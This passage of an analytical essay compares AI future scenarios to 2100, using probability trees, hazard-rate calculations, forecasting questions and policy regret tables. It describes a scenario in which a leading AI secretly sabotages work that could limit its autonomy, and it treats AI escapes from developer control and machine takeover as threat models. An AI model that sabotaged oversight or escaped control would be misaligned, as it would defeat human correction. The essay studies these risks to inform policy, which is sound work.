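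A policy faces a serious objection if nobody can write a believable story in which it works. Such a story is much weaker evidence for the policy, because the author chooses all the events. Plan A, for example, still leaves its politics unsettled, and the group itself warns that writers can become overconfident or too attached to one path.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are and says they are not predictions. It distinguishes uncertainty from risk, saying that when people do not know the range of possible outcomes, more data or calculation cannot give them the odds. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there.

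Critics reply that if authors provide no probabilities, readers will make up their own. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this objection in *Nature* in 2001, after the UN's climate panel published emissions scenarios without saying how likely they were. He thought even rough estimates from experts would be better than politicians' guesses. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, and that nobody can repeat a society's history.

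The British scenarios show how planners can weight futures without saying so. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it thought were the most relevant to its policies. This in effect gave the two slow scenarios a weight of zero. Testing a health plan against only the other three would not reveal what would go wrong if progress slowed.

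Treating all five scenarios as equally likely is also a judgement. Two have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, so equal weights imply probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Adding one more slow scenario would raise the probability of slow progress to 50%, even with no new evidence about AI.

Some decisions depend on a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. Judged only by expected loss, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 10%. A minister who rejects it on those grounds is acting as if the chance were lower. An inexpensive measure that helps in every scenario is worth taking whatever the odds. The office advises officials to look for actions that are useful in more than one scenario, which reduces but does not eliminate the decisions that depend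 on probabilities.

The British scenarios would be hard to assign probabilities to. They assume that the UK government does nothing new. The office also says that the real future will combine elements of all five and could move from one to another, so a 30% chance of Slow Burn has no clear meaning. Officials could instead estimate the chance of each of the three levels of capability at the end of 2030, since these are mutually exclusive.

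RAND's 2026 report, by Sarma and colleagues, uses forecasts alongside scenarios, prefers conditional questions, and advises planners to choose in advance the events that would make them rethink. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock suggested a similar combination in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Planners would attach several short-term questions to each scenario, and forecasters' answers would give early signs of which scenario the world was approaching.

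The approach works only if the scenarios differ on the chosen questions. AI writes all or nearly all code in four of the five British scenarios and is even more capable in the fifth, so seeing this happen would not help anyone tell them apart. Unemployment would be more useful, because it stays stable in Augmented Growth, reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy and goes higher still in Take-Off.

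### How the scenarios fit the three endings

At the end of 2030, four of the five British scenarios belong to the remainder, because machines do not yet exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. The exception, Take-Off, is closest to displacement. In it, the leading AI controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. People still sign off on major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. They may already be unable to overrule the machines, but nobody in the scenario openly tries to.

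None of the five scenarios is a case of subordination. The only one with the highest capability score has the lowest security score. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", from the 2023 set, came closer on its scores, with a 5 for capability and a 4 for safety, but the update merged it with a more dangerous scenario to create Take-Off. Officials who use the current set therefore cannot test a policy against a world in which far superior machines reliably obey, which would raise different problems, including who gives the orders.

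The scenarios also end too soon to settle what happens by 2100. The office adds a brief outlook to 2040 for each, but these leave several endings open. Slow Burn could give way to a sudden breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared. In Transformation Economy, people are likely to lose influence as they delegate more important decisions to AI, even if the machines remain secure. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this route to displacement.

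Most of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings stop between 2028 and 2032, but they cover more of the possibilities. In "Licensed utopia", researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, and an international treaty limits how capable licensed systems may become. Member countries vote each year on whether to raise the limit. Of both organisations' scenarios, this one comes closest to keeping machines subordinate. "The cognitive revolution" is harder to classify, because AI systems consult people about decisions but no longer act only in people's interest.

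"Loss of control" is clearly a displacement scenario, and its epilogue continues to 2196. By then 220 million people live in comfortable zones they are not allowed to leave, and the machines' joint successor has spread to hundreds of star systems.

Neither set contains a human-machine merger. No one in either set gains power by joining their mind to a machine, and the British report discusses neuroscience only as a source of ideas for better computers and AI models. This omission is reasonable for scenarios that end around 2030, because brain interfaces have improved slowly. Planners who extended the sets to 2100 would have to add the possibility. Adding it to the Centre's grid as a yes-or-no factor would double the number of combinations to 1,024.

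## Comparing the three endings step by step

Planners who extend their scenarios to 2100 can compare them only if they apply the same tests to each. Every probability and score below is illustrative unless it comes from a named source. Anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and recalculate.

### One date, one set of tests

The best-known stories end at different times: the race ending of *AI 2027* in 2030, Kurzweil's Singularity in 2045, and Amodei's essay five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. A forecaster can compare them by turning each into a claim about 31 December 2100. The claim should pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the *clairvoyance test*, which means that someone who could see the future could judge whether it was true without asking what it meant. "Will people still be in charge?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which people, and in charge of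 what.

The capability test could be whether machines outperform the best professionals on at least 95% of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the office and laboratory work people did in 2025. A group passes the authority test if it prevailed in every serious disagreement over force, resources or the creation of new minds in the previous ten years, and there was at least one such disagreement over each.

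| Story | Restated as a claim about 31 December 2100 |
|---|---|
| Amodei's obedient machines | Machines pass the capability test, and people pass the authority test |
| Kurzweil's merger | Composites pass the authority test, and their decisions depend on both the human and the machine part |
| The race ending of *AI 2027*; *Gradual Disempowerment* | Machines pass the authority test, or run a world without people |
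| "AI as Normal Technology" | Machines fail the capability test, and people pass the authority test |

The authority test could miss an imminent takeover, because machines waiting for a better moment could let people win every disagreement. Restating the stories as claims about 2100 also changes them. A machine takeover in 2090 would make the restated version of *AI 2027* true even if the events in the original never happened. Amodei made no claim about 2100, so the restated version of his essay requires machines to stay obedient for much longer than the original does.

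### One tree for four outcomes

A tree with two forks covers all four outcomes. At the first fork, machines have a 0.8 probability of passing the capability test by 2100. If they pass, final authority lies with people (0.5), composites (0.1) or machines (0.4). Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the top row of the table. Each of the other rows changes one of these probabilities. When the probability for one group changes, the other two groups divide the remainder in their original proportions.

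| Illustrative assumption | Subordination | Merger | Displacement | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Superhuman machines: 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Superhuman machines: 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Machines' share of authority: 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Machines' share of authority: 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Composites' share of authority: 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
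| Composites' share of authority: 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The probability of displacement is the product of two numbers, capability and the machines' share of authority, so halving either one halves it. The machines' share matters more in practice because people disagree about it much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, sceptics and concerned experts nearly agreed about capability, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Capability matters most for the remainder, and merger depends mainly on the composites' share.

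The probabilities at one fork can also depend on the outcome of another. Suppose superhuman machines have a 0.4 chance of arriving before 2050 and a 0.4 chance of arriving later. The chance that they end up in charge is 0.5 if they arrive early but only 0.3 if they arrive late, because people have had longer to prepare. The total probability of displacement is still 0.32. But a forecaster who learned in 2035 that such machines had arrived should raise it to 0.50, whereas the simpler tree would give 0.40.

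### Updating on a sign

To update the tree, a forecaster multiplies each outcome's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that outcome is coming, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI system has run for a month outside its developer's control. The forecaster thought this had a 40% chance of happening if displacement was coming and a 20% chance under any other outcome. The new probability of displacement is

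(0.32 × 0.40) / (0.32 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.20) = 0.48

If an escape is reported before the deadline, subordination falls to 0.30, merger to 0.06 and the remainder to 0.15. If the deadline passes without such a report, displacement should fall to 0.26. Someone who would raise her estimate after an escape but wouldn't lower it after years without one is not treating escapes as evidence. Two newspaper stories about the same escape are one piece of evidence, and counting them separately would wrongly raise displacement to 0.65.

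### Control has to last

The tree describes a single day in 2100, but subordination lasts only while people keep control. If the chance of losing control is 1% every year, people have a 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%, chance of keeping it for 75 years. Convergence Analysis similarly notes that a constant 1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe compounds to about 63% over a century, so it recommends strategies that keep reducing the risk over strategies that hold it at a low level.

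*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines the *hazard rate* as the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened already, and gives a general rule for risks that change. If the hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves smoothly every decade adds up to about 0.143 over 75 years, so people keep control with a probability of e^(−0.143), or 87%. The probability would be 82% if the risk stayed at 1% for the first ten years and then halved in a single step each decade.

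| Yearly risk of losing control (illustrative) | Still in control after 75 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 47% | 5% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every decade | 87% | 87% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 points a year | 27% | Less than 0.001% |

All three cases start with the same risk, so two people can agree about the danger next year and still expect very different long-run outcomes. The tree's 0.5 for human authority also implies a yearly risk of losing it. If superhuman machines arrived in 2050 with people in charge, a 50% chance that people were still in charge in 2100 would mean a risk of about 1.4% a year.

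People could regain control after losing it, unless they went extinct. If they had a 1% yearly chance of losing control and a 0.5% yearly chance of regaining it, they would be in charge about a third of the time in the long run.

One reason to expect the risk to fall is that people may learn to make machines safer. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same reduction and assumes that the danger ends once AI systems dominate top experts, for example because a system still under control can help align its successors. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

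*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows how much depends on this assumption. If humanity faced a constant 20% chance of catastrophe every century, it could expect to survive four centuries on average. At 0.1%, it could expect nearly a thousand centuries. People who think the present is very dangerous but expect a long future must therefore assume that the danger will be brief and the risk afterwards extremely low, which Thorstad argues is probably false. A reader of the paper's forum version replied that engineers routinely reduce failure rates by enormous factors.

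A risk that halves every decade falls about a thousandfold in a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying on a flight had roughly halved each decade since the late 1960s. Investigators achieved much of this by studying crashes, but nobody could study a permanent loss of control over AI and then try again. The comparison is more encouraging if smaller failures, such as an agent breaking out of a test, reveal the same faults that would cause a larger one.

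The risk could also rise. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth increases the extinction hazard if transformative AI runs the world and doesn't reduce existential risks. In one version of the model, the hazard rises steadily as consumption grows exponentially, and in another it levels off at a ceiling.

A record of safe years can't easily settle the dispute, because an estimate of the risk can fall while the risk itself stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, and constant either way. Her average estimate starts at 1.05%. After 50 years without a loss of control, she should think the lower figure much more likely, and her estimate drops to about 0.6%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents' task records, where the overall failure rate can appear to decline because the records mix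 tasks with different constant failure rates.

### Choosing signs to watch for

Questions in forecasting tournaments need clear answers, which makes them narrow. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock suggested grouping them into clusters to address larger questions. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), he and Scoblic tied each cluster to a scenario. If the forecasts in one cluster all move the same way, planners get a warning before any of the events happens.

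Scoblic and Tetlock's example used four scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they asked whether China would control the island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. But a question is useful only if either answer has a real chance of being correct. Growth above 10% was always unlikely, so its absence is weak evidence about China's position in 2050.

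The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding such questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) held hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely defined questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

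The researchers then calculated how much of the uncertainty about extinction each answer could be expected to remove. The example escape above, with chances of 40% and 20%, would remove about 3.4% of the uncertainty about displacement. An escape with chances of 2% and 1% would have the same likelihood ratio but remove only about 0.1%, because it would probably never happen.

By this measure, the interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. Those due between 2050 and 2070 were eleven times as informative, but chance could explain that difference. Both groups' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. For the superforecasters, this question removed 3.55%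 of the uncertainty on average, but most of that came from one person. This forecaster thought the event was 0.5% likely and would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Seven superforecasters also considered combinations of four warning signs: the exclusion of people from ordinary life, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction, an AI accident that kills over a million people without an effective response, and a costly shutdown of a power-seeking system. If all four occurred, their average estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from about 1% to 10%. Even then, these sceptics would give a lower estimate than the study's experts, who already averaged 17%.

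The experts expected the answers to questions about 2050–2070 to remove about 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. If they are right, most of the useful evidence will arrive too late to guide decisions this decade. But the samples were tiny, and people may not change their minds as they predict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether they do when the first questions resolve in 2030. In the meantime, the public can forecast extinction and four of the most informative signs on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

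A cluster also needs evidence that people on both sides would accept. In the earlier collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that concerned experts cared most about alignment research, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The following questions apply the two methods to the common tree. All percentages are illustrative. The last two columns give the probability of the outcome after each answer.

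| Question and deadline (end of year) | Outcome it favours | Chance of "yes" if that outcome is coming / otherwise | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032: In a blind trial run by a government institute, do people using weaker AI find 90% of the faults the best model has planted in research code? | Subordination | 50% / 30% | 53% | 32% |
| 2030: Has a leading AI company published a year of audited figures on how often staff reverse its AI's research decisions? | Subordination | 40% / 30% | 47% | 36% |
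| 2035: Has an American, European or Chinese regulator approved a brain implant for healthy adults? | Merger | 30% / 10% | 21% | 6% |
| 2040: In a preregistered trial of reasoning, do healthy people with implants beat equally skilled people who use the same AI through a screen? | Merger | 25% / 5% | 30% | 6% |
| 2030: Has METR or a government institute reported an AI system that ran for 30 days outside its developer's control? | Displacement | 40% / 20% | 48% | 26% |
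| 2035: Does any G20 country have a law that prevents officials and courts from overturning some class of AI decisions? | Displacement | 15% / 5% | 59% | 30% |
| 2032: Is the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index less than 5 points above the best at the end of 2029? | Remainder | 40% / 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 2032: Have the United States and China ratified a treaty that caps the computing power of training runs? | Remainder | 20% / 10% | 33% | 18% |

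Most of these questions concern oversight or the value of a human part, because capability alone barely distinguishes the three endings. If both displacement questions resolved "yes" and the answers were independent, the probability of displacement would rise to 74%. The answers might not be independent, since an escape could make legislators less willing to give machines unreviewable powers.

People may also misjudge how likely a sign is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 7.2% chance, and experts 25%, to the score AI later achieved on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A forecaster surprised by such a result should ask whether she misjudged how fast AI was progressing before she concludes anything about who will control AI.

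### Three policies

A government could spend more on alignment and oversight or on brain interfaces, or it could slow AI development. The next table scores each policy against doing nothing new, depending on where the world would otherwise be heading. The number in brackets is the policy's *regret*, the difference between its score and the best score in the same row.

| Where the world is heading (illustrative) | Alignment and oversight | Brain interfaces | Slower development |
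|---|---|---|---|
| Subordination, 0.40 | +2 (0) | +1 (1) | −3 (5) |
| Merger, 0.08 | +1 (3) | +4 (0) | −2 (6) |
| Displacement, 0.32 | +6 (2) | 0 (8) | +8 (0) |
| Remainder, 0.20 | 0 (2) | +2 (0) | −1 (3) |
| Average score, weighted by probability | 2.80 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Largest regret | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The scores reflect simple assumptions. Alignment work makes existing control more secure and may prevent displacement. Brain interfaces help paralysed patients in most futures but do nothing to stop a takeover. Slower development gives people more time to prevent displacement, but it delays new medicines if the machines would have obeyed anyway. Convergence Analysis notes that people might prefer AGI to arrive sooner if alignment proved easy.

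Alignment and oversight has the highest average and the smallest maximum regret, even though it is the best policy in only one row. It is *robust*, meaning that it does tolerably well under every outcome. Its average stays the highest for any probability of displacement between about 6% and 64%, provided the other outcomes keep their relative proportions. Brain interfaces have the highest average below that range, and slower development has the highest above it.

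The ranking is more sensitive to the scores. If slower development scored 14 instead of 8 when displacement was coming, it would have the highest average at the tree's original probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any delay might well choose such a score. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecasts and reach different conclusions because they value outcomes differently or have different options.

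Treating the policies as rivals can also mislead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes *state hazard*, the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Slower progress through the same capability levels leaves total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard.

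The calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock* starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe when companies develop AI at full speed, with the hazard split equally between the two kinds. If they halved their pace but learned nothing extra about safety, state hazard would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88%. If they instead added a year of safety research before this period began, the chance would fall to about 39%, not counting any danger during that year. Slowing down therefore helps in this model only if people use the time to make AI safer.

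A government can change its policy between now and 2100. Sarma and colleagues want strategies to be flexible and adaptive as well as robust. For example, a government could fund alignment work now and negotiate the terms of a slowdown in advance. It could then start the slowdown if AI systems automated more than half of AI research, which is one of the warning signs they suggest. It could also increase funding for brain interfaces if people with implants began to outperform people using a screen. The plan would fail if a sign appeared too late to act on.

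### Invented numbers, missing outcomes and human choice

These numbers are guesses. If the chance of superhuman machines is between 0.5 and 0.95 and the machines' share of authority is between 0.05 and 0.7, the chance of displacement could be anywhere from 2.5% to 67%. A government therefore can't use the tree to learn how likely displacement is, but it can use it to see which judgements a recommendation depends on. With these scores, the case for alignment work holds across nearly all of that range, while the case for slowing down depends heavily on how bad someone thinks displacement would be. Writing the numbers down also lets other people check them.

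Neither the forecasters nor their critics have a track record for questions like the ones on this tree. Some critics call any forecast decades ahead worthless, often citing Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, whose accuracy declined as events became more distant. But *Long range subjective probability* (2016), by Tetlock and co-authors, explains that this research had no data directly testing whether forecasts beyond three or five years are futile.

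A tree can also miss outcomes its author did not consider. This one omits a stand-off in which people and superior machines can block each other, and a future from Borretti's map in which superintelligent machines with their own goals mostly leave people alone and go to another star. Giving such arrangements a tenth of the branch with superhuman machines would raise the remainder from 0.20 to 0.28 and reduce displacement to 0.29. The tree also omits cases in which composites or machines take charge without exceeding people at nearly all cognitive work.

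The remainder can include the probability of unimagined futures, but forecasters can't tell how to update it on evidence such as an escape, because nobody can say how likely an escape would be in a future nobody has thought of. They can reduce the problem by comparing trees that different people have built. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's structure and filling in one's own probabilities. If the answer changes a lot, the original tree probably left out something important.

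The hardest objection is that the outcome depends on what people choose. A minister deciding whether to slow AI development can't treat her own decision as outside her control, so the probability of displacement is more useful to her if forecasters estimate it separately for each option. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried this on a smaller question in a 2023 workshop. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

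Separate estimates can still make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose a severe AI incident raises the chance of displacement from 20% to 50%, and a slowdown would reduce it to 40% after an incident or 15% without one. If governments slow down whenever there is an incident, and only then, forecasters will correctly expect displacement in 40% of the futures with a slowdown and 20% of those without one. Slowing down then appears to double the risk, even though it reduces the risk in both cases. The minister therefore needs to ask how likely displacement is with and without a slowdown when everything else she knows about the world is the same.
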